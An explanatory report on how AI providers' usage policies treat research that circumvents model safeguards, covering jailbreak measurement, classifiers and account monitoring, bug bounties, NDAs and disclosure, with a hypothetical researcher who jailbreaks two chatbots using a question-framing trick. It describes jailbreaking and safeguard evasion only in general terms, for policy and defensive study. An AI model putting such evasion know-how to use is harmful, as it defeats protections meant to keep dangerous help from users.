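# Research exemptions in AI usage rules: permission to circumvent safeguards, and the disclosure and publication of what is found

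## Why testing a model's safeguards can break the rules

A research exemption is a clause or agreement that lets researchers do what the rules for using an AI model otherwise forbid. Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage policies that list permitted and forbidden uses. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to get around the protections on their models. Those protections sometimes fail, and somebody has to try to get around them to learn how easily they fail. Anyone who tries without the provider's agreement breaks the policy, whatever the motive. Exemptions specify who may try, on what conditions, and what they may do with the results.

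### Safeguards and how to measure them

Safeguards are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Providers use several at once. In refusal training, developers teach the model to decline certain requests. Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that scan requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Providers also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, is visible only across many interactions. Providers can also limit who has access to the model.

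*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a request fails, an outside user often cannot tell whether the model declined, a filter caught the request or the interface cut the answer short.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes researchers in Italy who got past the controls of 31 AI systems by changing the literary style of their requests. In the same article, Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". He also runs a company that helps firms secure AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The most worrying kind of jailbreak is a universal one, a single technique that unblocks a wide range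 of harmful requests.

A tester can measure a safeguard less aggressively by sending a fixed list of forbidden requests and counting the refusals, but this reliably detects only frequent failures. If a safeguard fails on one request in a hundred, the chance that a thousand independent test requests all miss the flaw is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If it fails on one request in 100,000, that chance is 99%, so a test with no failures is very weak evidence that the safeguard is sound. Someone who thought the safeguard was equally likely to be perfect or to have this rarer flaw should raise their probability that it is perfect from 50% to about 50.25%.

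In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives this limit in general form. After auditing eight evaluation suites, Kaur judges current benchmarks large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The same mathematics applies to deliberate attacks. An attack is informative only to the degree that it would get through a weak safeguard and fail against a strong one.

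Real attackers search for a request that works and then reuse it, rather than drawing requests at random. So a provider most needs to know how much effort a capable person must spend to get past its safeguards, and to find out, it needs capable people to try. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. In conventional security, a red team has the owner's authorization by definition. AI researchers use the term for testing with or without consent, so it doesn't tell readers whether the testing was authorized, which is the point in dispute.

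Anthropic's own work shows what a serious test of safeguards involves. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers worked with HackerOne, a company that runs programs for outside security testers, and invited people to look for universal jailbreaks. They supplied ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons whose answers were not hazardous, so that testers could demonstrate a jailbreak without spreading dangerous information. An automated grader scored how much of the forbidden detail each answer contained. The researchers estimated from usage logs, which they checked against a survey of participants, that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which covers the successor system, also credits outside attackers, including the British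 government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

Outside testing has also found that multiple frontier models fail to meet a deliberately low standard, which FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets as reasonable protection against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks.

### How a usage policy binds a user

A usage policy has contractual force because the terms of service incorporate it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, a person agrees to the terms by using the service and must then follow the usage policies too. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, work the same way, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* apply the same arrangement to companies and developers. A research purpose does not by itself exempt anyone from these policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies*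 (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibit even "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, undated but current in late 2026, requires prior authorization for jailbreaking.

The easiest penalty for a provider to impose is restricting or closing the user's account. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit access, or suspend or terminate the account. Its consumer terms allow suspension without notice if the company believes that a user has breached them, and subscribers whose accounts it terminates for a violation get no refund. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account once it determines that a breach has occurred. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated on May 4, 2026, the company considers the severity of the violation and whether the user has a history of violations. Both companies allow appeals.

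Under these contracts, a breach can have consequences beyond losing the account, though their extent differs by company. Consumers who accept Anthropic's terms promise to cover the company's costs, including legal fees, arising from a breach or an alleged breach. They also agree not to oppose an injunction over a breach of the restrictions on use, which include a ban on bypassing protective measures. Anthropic also reserves the right to pass users' inputs and outputs to law enforcement. OpenAI requires only businesses and organisations to promise to cover its costs. It sends most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use or abuse. Whether a judge would enforce such clauses against an academic is a separate question. Losing the account is the more immediate threat, since many researchers need it for all their other work.

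### The provider's problem and the researcher's

A provider sees an account, a payment method and a stream of text. A researcher probing a safeguard keeps rewording forbidden requests until something works. A criminal does the same, so their logs can look identical.

Some people who jailbreak models are criminals. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals in August 2026, with a public price list. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok model. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by the threat-intelligence group Open Measures, which found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, refine them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. The article adds that merely breaking a model's rules can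 be legal, which makes it harder to separate criminals from other jailbreakers.

If a provider excused everyone who claimed to be doing research, every seller would make that claim, because it is easy to make, and the provider would end up excusing everyone. An exemption therefore has to depend on something harder to fake.

A provider could try to tell researchers from attackers by checking their identity or by looking at their conduct. In a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) proposed to protect only researchers who test models that are in scope, report what they find on a set schedule, harm no users or systems and respect strict privacy rules. These conditions are verifiable, as he said, but some only after the testing is done. A provider deciding whether to cut off an account during an apparent attack cannot wait for the report.

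Asking permission first would solve this for the provider but create a different problem for the researcher. If a company chooses who may test its model, a favourable result carries less weight, because readers cannot know whom the company turned away. It carries even less if the testers signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what it covers. Longpre and colleagues cite a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups that companies cannot "assign and mark their own homework". They also report researchers' impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get into its access programs, and that people without connections may never hear back. Some researchers may choose less contentious problems to avoid trouble.

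That evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It shows that the worry exists among people who do this work, but not how often a company has shut out a critic. Findings from tests that a company consented to can still be useful. A government institute that attacks Anthropic's classifiers with Anthropic's cooperation, for example, has little reason to overstate how well they work. For any permitted test, it matters who chose the testers and who could have stopped them from publishing.

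### Four kinds of work

"AI safety research" covers activities that the rules treat very differently.

Ordinary benchmarking runs a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics or coding problems, and scores the answers. OpenAI expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its limits on training rival models, and most such work needs no exemption. But when a benchmark is made up of harmful requests, the tester is asking for things that the policy forbids, even without using any trick to get around the safeguards.

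Testing safeguards is different because the tester is trying to get past them, which the usage policies forbid unless the provider has agreed.

Other people use a model as a tool for security or biology research. Someone looking for flaws in an employer's network wants the model's answer, and the safeguard is an obstacle to getting it. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the user owns or has authorization to test, and it states that running into a block is not by itself a violation. The usual remedy for this group is vetted access, in which the provider checks a user's identity and purpose, then reduces or removes some safeguards for that user. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program along these lines. Admission to such a program does not in itself give a person permission to attack the safeguards that remain.

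Finally, some researchers study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher who runs one on a private machine has no account to lose and no provider reading the logs, although a licence may still set conditions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such models largely lack the safeguards a provider adds at deployment, and that testers can attack the bare weights with minimal restriction. A failure in one of these models may reveal something about refusal training, but little about the classifiers and monitoring around a commercial product. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers would rather test the deployed systems that millions of people use.

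### What software security had already worked out

Software companies faced the same conflict earlier, when outsiders began to probe their products for flaws. The security field developed three practices that AI researchers now borrow. A bug bounty is a program that invites outsiders to find flaws within a stated scope and usually pays for them. A safe harbor is an advance promise not to punish good-faith research with lawsuits (a legal safe harbor) or account closures (a technical one). In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay. The period in which the flaw stays private is called the embargo.

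All three depend on some notion of good faith. In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidelines saying that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, defined roughly as testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition beyond security to attempts to draw out any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows.

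In his October 2024 talk, Longpre said that Google paid upwards of 12 million dollars a year in bounties and that AI had nothing comparable for most of its risks. That is no longer quite true, because by August 2025 Anthropic was describing an ongoing bug bounty for its defenses. His other complaint is harder to fix. A typical software flaw is in one product, and its maker can patch it, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once, which makes it unclear whom to tell.

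### An invented researcher

In this hypothetical example, Hanneke Bos is a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at a small university and knows nobody at an AI company. While running a chemistry benchmark on an open-weight model on her own machine, she notices that framing a question in a certain way gets answers the model normally withholds. She writes ten questions that sound alarming but have answers in any school textbook. Using her ordinary paid account with a large provider, she asks its chatbot all ten in plain words, and the safeguards block every one. When she uses her framing, the chatbot answers eight, and a second provider's model answers five.

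Nobody could do harm with those thirteen answers. They give a would-be attacker no uplift, meaning no help beyond what other tools already offer. But Bos has bypassed two companies' safeguards without asking either for permission. She does not know whether the same framing would also get answers that could do harm, and the direct way to find out is to ask for some. A workshop deadline is six weeks away. The next morning she finds an email from the first provider warning her about activity on her account.

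## What providers' rules say about circumventing safeguards

Whether Hanneke Bos broke a rule depends on whose chatbot she used and when. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid what she did. In mid-2024, she could have made a decent case that either company's usage policy allowed it, because OpenAI exempted some research and Anthropic's ban on circumventing safeguards covered only attempts to get harmful answers.

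*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that five providers had in force in November 2025. The table below gives the clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in the last row by the paper's findings on Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Text and date | What it forbids | Who may permit it | Does it name research? |
|---|---|---|---|
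| OpenAI usage policy, January 10, 2024 | Circumventing "safeguards or safety mitigations" | OpenAI, by supporting the work | Yes. Research that followed OpenAI's publication rules was exempt |
| OpenAI usage policy, October 29, 2025 | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Nobody named | No |
| OpenAI usage policy, November 20, 2026 | The same two, word for word | OpenAI, case by case, for specific partners | Only as an allowed use in the part on training models |
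| OpenAI Terms of Use for individuals, January 1, 2026 | Bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Nobody named | No |
| Anthropic usage policy, June 6, 2024 | Bypassing restrictions in order to get harmful outputs | Anthropic, by approving a use case | No |
| Anthropic usage policy, copy of November 26, 2026 | Intentionally bypassing or interfering with restrictions or guardrails | Anthropic, in advance | Not in this clause. Another section exempts authorized security research |
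| Google, xAI and DeepSeek, November 2025 | "Platform abuse", which often includes breaching guardrails | Outside the comparison | Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms prohibit such research |

### How OpenAI's research exemption disappeared

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI reorganized its usage policy into three lists. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes one of them as "universal" prohibitions. The website WiredWhite carries an undated copy of the rules for users of any OpenAI service. The fourth rule banned circumventing safeguards, with exceptions for work "supported by OpenAI", such as that of the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, and for circumvention "related to research conducted in accordance with our Sharing & Publication Policy", which governs how people make public what they do with OpenAI's models.

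The research exception was the more generous because it required no application. A postdoc who knew nobody at OpenAI could use it, like anyone else, by following the publication rules. It was also loosely written, since it did not define research and OpenAI often could not check whether someone had followed the publication rules until there was something to publish.

OpenAI's own page included the exemption on April 27, 2024. The exemption was gone from the text that took effect on October 29, 2025, which OpenAI had posted by October 3. The policy's changelog lists no revisions between January 10, 2024 and January 29, 2025. If the changelog is complete, the exemption lasted at least a year, and OpenAI removed it in either the January 2025 or the October 2025 revision.

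OpenAI more likely removed the exemption in October than in January. It describes the January revision as a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws", whereas in October it introduced a single set of policies for all its products. These descriptions are weak evidence, though, because neither mentions safeguards. The changelog doesn't mention the exemption or its removal at all.

The October 2025 text of OpenAI's Usage Policies contains two bare phrases, "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", under the heading "Protect people", in the same list as threats, weapons development and real-money gambling. OpenAI still had the same wording on its site on November 7, 2025, after the text took effect, and the policy effective November 20, 2026 keeps both phrases unchanged. OpenAI's summary of the 2026 changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, lists four changes,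 none of which concerns safety testing.

The separate Terms of Use that individual customers accept ban bypassing safety mitigations, with no exception for research. The ban was already in the terms that OpenAI (2024) dated December 11, 2024. If the changelog is right, the exemption was also in force that month, so one OpenAI document permitted ChatGPT users to do research that another prohibited.

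OpenAI keeps the ban in its current Terms of Use, effective January 1, 2026. The terms also prohibit customers from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so using a script to run a benchmark through the consumer chatbot breaks them, whatever the benchmark contains. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface (API) are covered by its Business Terms instead.

OpenAI's Terms of Use still require customers to follow its publication rules. Its *Sharing & publication policy* includes misuse of its systems and approaches to red teaming among its research questions. A researcher can therefore find her topic on OpenAI's list of research questions and her method on its list of prohibited uses.

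### Where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins

OpenAI's November 2026 policy adds a sentence that permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". The policy does not define evaluation, unsolicited safety testing or safeguards.

The sentence's position helps a little in interpreting it. It ends a part that bars customers from using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, and it allows evaluation "within these boundaries". It reads most naturally as reassurance that the limits on training do not apply to ordinary evaluation. On that reading, it does not change the ban on safety testing, which is in a different part.

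The policy could be read more generously, because AI researchers often use "evaluation" to include attacks. Longpre and colleagues call red teaming "a subset of evaluation". If OpenAI used the word in that sense, one part of its policy permits what another part forbids. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since the ban would then forbid almost nothing.

Running mathematics problems through a model is clearly evaluation, while searching for phrasings that defeat its refusals is clearly safety testing and also circumvents safeguards. The most common kind of safety benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests in plain words, is harder to classify. It is a benchmark in the ordinary sense, but it also tests safety, and nobody at OpenAI asked for it. If the line depends on technique, the benchmark is permitted because it uses no trick, though some of the requests may break other rules. It is forbidden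 if the line depends on what the tester is trying to learn. The same doubt applies to a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions written to catch models that refuse too much, even though each question is unobjectionable.

The list supports the stricter view because OpenAI bans circumvention as a separate item, so the ban on unsolicited safety testing would be redundant unless it also covered tests that don't circumvent safeguards. But items in such lists often overlap, and on the stricter view OpenAI would have to treat much ordinary academic benchmarking as a violation. The text doesn't settle which view is correct. A researcher who sends plain requests and has no use for the harmful answers can reasonably argue that the ban doesn't apply, but can't safely rely on that argument as permission if they need to keep the account.

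OpenAI's policy forbids using its services for unsolicited safety testing but doesn't specify what is being tested. The target could be OpenAI's own models or another company's system that someone attacks with ChatGPT's help. The neighbouring item on "our safeguards" makes OpenAI's models the likelier target, but the wording covers both.

"Unsolicited" implies that OpenAI allows testing it has asked for, but the ban on circumvention has no such qualifier. An invited tester who gets past a filter has still circumvented a safeguard, so the invitation should cover circumvention as well as testing.

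The 2026 policy also describes a way to get permission, which the 2025 text lacked. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to "certain restrictions" after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the applicable safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception may require a written agreement, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy does not identify the restrictions OpenAI is willing to lift, and its one worked example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The policy also gives no procedure for applying. Davidson and colleagues found the same problem in the 2025 text, which required OpenAI's approval for national security uses but did not link to a direct way of seeking it.

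Leaving these terms vague has some merit. A precise boundary would show people who sell jailbreaks how far they could go without breaking the rules, and a company with a broad ban can still choose to ignore harmless tests. But researchers bear the risk of guessing wrong about what is allowed. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then limit their own work to what that person did. If so, what counts as acceptable testing depends in practice on which early testers happened to keep their accounts.

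### Anthropic's wider ban

Anthropic has broadened its ban on jailbreaking but has kept the power to grant exceptions. Its policy effective June 6, 2024 banned intentionally bypassing restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" unless Anthropic approved the use case.

In the November 26, 2026 copy of its rules, Anthropic bars users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails". Harmful output is now only one example of what the ban covers, and getting around the sign-up process is another. The rules now refer to "prior authorization" instead of an approved use case.

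The change matters most to careful researchers. In 2026, the ban covers people who test Anthropic's safeguards uninvited, even if they ask only questions with harmless answers. In 2024, it arguably did not cover them, because they were not seeking harmful output.

It is uncertain when the wording changed. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced revisions effective September 15, 2025, including a new section on attacks against computer systems. The update does not mention jailbreaking, but Anthropic presented it as a summary of only some of the changes.

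The usage policy does not explain how to obtain authorization. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated March 16, covers only government customers and does not mention research. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for an agency after considering factors such as the agency's legal authorities and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. These exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in the company's own risk classification. A university group that wants permission therefore needs to go through a bug bounty or a direct agreement with the company.

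Researchers who read only the jailbreaking clause can miss others that affect them. The policy's protection for authorized security research applies only to the section on computer systems. Even if it covered jailbreaking, it would rarely help, because it requires the system owner's consent, and Anthropic owns the model, Claude.

Another clause forbids using Claude to circumvent the guardrails or terms "of other platforms or services". This is relevant to automated red teaming, an established research method in which software, often another language model, generates the attacks. A group that uses Claude to write attacks on another company's chatbot may break Anthropic's policy as well as that company's. The clause has no provision for authorization, so it is unclear whether the other company's consent would be enough.

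Rules on training models with AI outputs can also limit work on defenses. Anthropic requires prior authorization to train an AI model on Claude's outputs, which would include training a detector on answers produced by a jailbreak. OpenAI's restriction is narrower and covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own models or services. But OpenAI offers moderation tools to developers, so a detector might count as a substitute.

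### Google, xAI and models reached through a cloud

All five companies that Davidson and colleagues examined prohibited platform abuse. This category often included breaching guardrails, but also getting around bans and coordinating malicious activity, so a company that prohibits platform abuse may not have a clause on safeguards. The researchers nevertheless conclude that studies of how easily users can breach guardrails would be off limits, "red-teaming or not". That is a sensible working assumption for Google, xAI and DeepSeek, based on terms that are now a year old.

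Davidson and colleagues could not easily tell which of Google's rules applied to what. They found separate terms for the Gemini API, terms for Google's APIs in general, and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. They also describe the clauses as broad and vague.

They propose that providers add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, modelled on the licences under which academics already use proprietary software and data. It would permit genuine research under ethical oversight, including research on sensitive topics. A university ethics committee's approval would give providers hard-to-fake evidence that the research is genuine. But the addendum would still not cover journalists and independent testers, who usually have no such committee.

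Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud, such as Microsoft's Azure. Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and notes that developers' contracts with such distributors often contain use restrictions. He could not tell how far those contracts alter the developer's own policy. For Anthropic's models this is clear, because the company's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to them, including through cloud providers and authorized resellers.

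### Open-weight licences

A developer that lets people download its model can still restrict what they do with it by writing conditions into the model's copyright licence. Anyone who uses the model under that licence accepts the conditions. Of the 30 developers that Klyman studied in April 2024, 12 released the weights of their main models. Meta attached a use policy to the licence for its Llama 2 model, and more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the same licence. A researcher who downloads a modified model from a small lab may therefore have to follow Meta's conditions.

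These restrictions mostly concern what people produce and for what purpose. Klyman found that 26 of the 30 policies, which cover both open and closed developers, explicitly ban disinformation and 26 explicitly ban harassment, but only seven explicitly ban weapons. A licence may or may not also forbid tampering with the model's safety training, which matters because anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain it until it stops refusing.

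A model's refusal is poor evidence of what its licence forbids, because it may reflect only a training choice. Klyman separates the policy that governs a model's behaviour from the policy that governs its users, and points out that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

Use policies are harder to enforce for a downloaded model than for a hosted service. The developer has no logs to read and no account to close, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way and then take legal action over the licence. Klyman considers use policies difficult to enforce in practice even for developers that host their models.

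This freedom depends on where the model runs. A researcher who tests the same open-weight model through a company's servers is again a customer, with an account and a set of terms. DeepSeek released its weights, but Klyman found use restrictions in its terms of service. Mistral, a French developer, also released its weights and placed restrictions in the terms for its API and chatbot.

### The clauses applied to Bos

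Bos began by running a chemistry benchmark on an open-weight model on her own machine. Only the model's licence applied to that, not any provider's usage policy. If the licence resembles Llama 2's, she should check whether it bans her use of the model, though recording answers for a study is not obviously banned. She can keep testing her framing there without asking anyone's permission.

The two companies' rules differ on the ten questions she sent to a commercial chatbot in plain words. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, she could call this benchmarking, but "unsolicited safety testing" describes it at least as well, because she wrote the questions to see whether the safeguards would react and OpenAI had not asked her to. Under Anthropic's policy, the plain questions were fine because she bypassed nothing, the answers were in any school textbook, and having a question blocked is not in itself a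 violation.

Sending the same questions in her framing breaks both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's usage policy and Terms of Use both ban circumventing safeguards, and Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing guardrails without authorization. Because the answers were harmless, she did not break either company's rules on weapons, and this may count in her favour in a review of her account. But the bans on circumvention apply even when the answers are harmless. If the second provider was Google, xAI or DeepSeek, she should assume that she broke its terms too.

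In June 2024, OpenAI's usage policy would have exempted the same messages if she had followed its publication rules, and Anthropic's clause would arguably not have covered them, because she was not seeking harmful output.

If the warning email came from Anthropic, she would break a separate rule by opening a new account to finish the experiment. That rule prohibits using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and it has no provision for authorization. She can still ask for permission to continue. Anthropic requires permission in advance, so it would cover her next test but not the questions she has already sent.

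## Permission through bug bounties and commissioned red teaming

Bos needs permission before she tests anything else. Providers mainly give it by running bug bounties, hiring specialist testers, admitting outside researchers to access programs, and letting government institutes test models before release. A researcher without contacts can realistically apply only to the bounties and the access programs.

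### What each route permits

Researcher access programs mostly provide free or cheaper use of a model, which doesn't by itself lift the ban on circumventing safeguards. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that some of them subsidised researchers' use because robust testing is expensive.

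Harrington and Vermeulen also found that developers could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Their interviews date mostly from March and April 2024, so individual programs have probably changed, but developers still have an incentive to favour such research.

Contracted testers often get far more access than customers do. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio worked with several checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), including a "railfree" one without surrounding guardrails or learned refusals. Without OpenAI's Codex software around it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on a test of virology knowledge. Such a score measures what a model can do for someone who has already got past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them, so a provider also needs people to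 attack the protected product. OpenAI cites external jailbreak testing, along with its own tests, to support its claim that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Government institutes depend on the provider's agreement too. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024 on an earlier pledge to the British institute, but that outsiders could not be sure whether OpenAI had given the British testers any model before launch.

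Bug bounties accept the widest range of people, though the public ones tend to exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It pays for problems such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who have one to its private campaigns. One example it gives of an out-of-scope report is a jailbreak that returns information anyone could find with a search engine, a description that closely fits Bos's thirteen textbook answers.

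### From application to payment

Under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, applicants fill in a form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Successful applicants get an invitation through HackerOne, sign an NDA and open a separate developer account under an email address that HackerOne supplies. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers running. They can submit jailbreaks at any time. Anthropic grades each one and pays up to $35,000 if it is new and universal.

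Anthropic's 2024 round shows how selective this can be. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 800 applications, from which the company invited 405 people based on their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". An estimated 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on testing, or about 26 hours each. The researchers concluded that the classifiers had defended against universal jailbreaks over that time. This is good evidence that the classifiers can withstand skilled people working for a few days, but weaker evidence that they can withstand a group with months to spend.

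OpenAI's process is similar: it invites a list of trusted biology testers and also accepts new applications. Applicants to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) supplied their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and had to have an existing ChatGPT account. If OpenAI sent the warning Bos received and then closed her account, she would no longer have the account she needs to apply for permission.

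Anthropic and OpenAI both began with separate rounds and later made their programs permanent. Anthropic set out its earlier terms in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from the summer of 2024, and in its announcement of a round that ended on May 18, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later it moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed its first round with the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) gives the testing dates for the GPT-5.5 round. OpenAI announced its current program on July 9 (OpenAI, 2026).

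| Program | Target | Harms in scope | Top reward | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | $15,000 | Applications until August 16, 2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Until May 18, 2025 |
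| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Classifiers on its latest model | Biology | $35,000 | Ongoing |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry, ten questions | $25,000 | Testing from July 29, 2025 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry, ten questions | $25,000 | Testing from September 16, 2025 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app | Biology, five questions | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | April 28 to July 27, 2026 |
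| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Biology | $50,000 | Ongoing |

Both companies have at least doubled their rewards but narrowed the subject matter to biology. Bos works on chemistry, so it isn't clear that either current program covers her work.

OpenAI's announcements don't include results, such as the number of participants, the hours they spent or whether anyone has won. The decision to double the reward could mean either that nobody had won and OpenAI wanted stronger testers, or that people had won and it wanted more of what they were finding.

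### Who decides that a jailbreak is universal

In its first three rounds, OpenAI asked for one prompt that gets answers to every question from a fresh chat. From September 2025 it added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. If success on each question is independent of the others, a prompt that works on any given question 80% of the time would clear all ten questions in a single pass only 11% of the time, and all five of the GPT-5.5 questions 33% of the time. An attacker with one specific question would still find that prompt very useful. So even if OpenAI announced that nobody had claimed the top reward, a technique that reliably answered nine questions out of ten could still exist. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success, at its discretion.

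Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, applying an internal rubric and reserving the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". Its researchers have published more about grading than the bounty terms include. In the protocol that Cunningham and colleagues describe, testers try to jailbreak a model on eight questions, and an answer counts as a success if the automated grader gives it at least half the score that a model without safeguards earns. That threshold makes sense because a jailbreak often makes the answer worse, and an attacker gains little from a vague one.

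In both bounties, the company rates the severity of flaws in its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that this gives companies a reason to understate the severity of findings, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both write from experience, but they would also benefit from the changes they want. FAR.AI reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

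They propose that companies publish a rubric clear enough for a specialist to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics. A very detailed biology rubric might show attackers which details matter, so some of it would probably have to stay private. Appeals could still work because the expert could read the private part.

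### Conditions on invited testers

Permission covers only the stated scope. The GPT-5.5 bounty round gave participants permission to attack the model in Codex Desktop but not in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise restricts the model it provides for free to authorized red teaming. It has some reason to worry about other uses. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks on their classifiers, they excluded users who had 5% or less of their requests blocked, because those users might have joined for the free access.

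The separate account protects both the tester and the provider because it lets the provider distinguish authorized attacks from criminal ones, which is otherwise hard to do from the logs. A participant who runs the same attack from a personal account loses this protection.

Handling harmful answers has become a bigger issue as the bounties have changed. In 2024 Anthropic used questions with non-hazardous answers, but the 2026 terms ask for jailbreaks that reveal highly specific harmful information about biological threats, so a successful participant may end up with dangerous text on a laptop. The public pages of the two companies' bounties have no instructions for storing or deleting it, though the agreements that participants sign may include some. Anthropic may use, store, share or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further.

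Neither company publicly limits its power to remove a participant. When OpenAI replaced the GPT-5.5 round, it promised to keep that model in scope until the date it had announced, which helps people halfway through an attack. But that promise doesn't guarantee any individual's place, and both companies' general terms still allow them to suspend accounts.

### What the NDA forbids

Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that the program exists and that they are in it. They need express permission to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. OpenAI's terms for its 2025 rounds and the GPT-5.5 round put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA. None of the public terms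 gives an end date for confidentiality.

There is a good case for keeping a working universal jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone who reads it can use it, and the people with the most to gain are those the safeguards are meant to stop. Keeping the questions and classifiers secret is also reasonable, since later testers could prepare for the questions if they leaked.

The case for secrecy is weaker once a company fixes a jailbreak, but a small variation may still work, and the original may work on another company's model. These are reasons to withhold the prompt and the harmful answers. They don't justify stopping a researcher from saying that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took until June to fix it.

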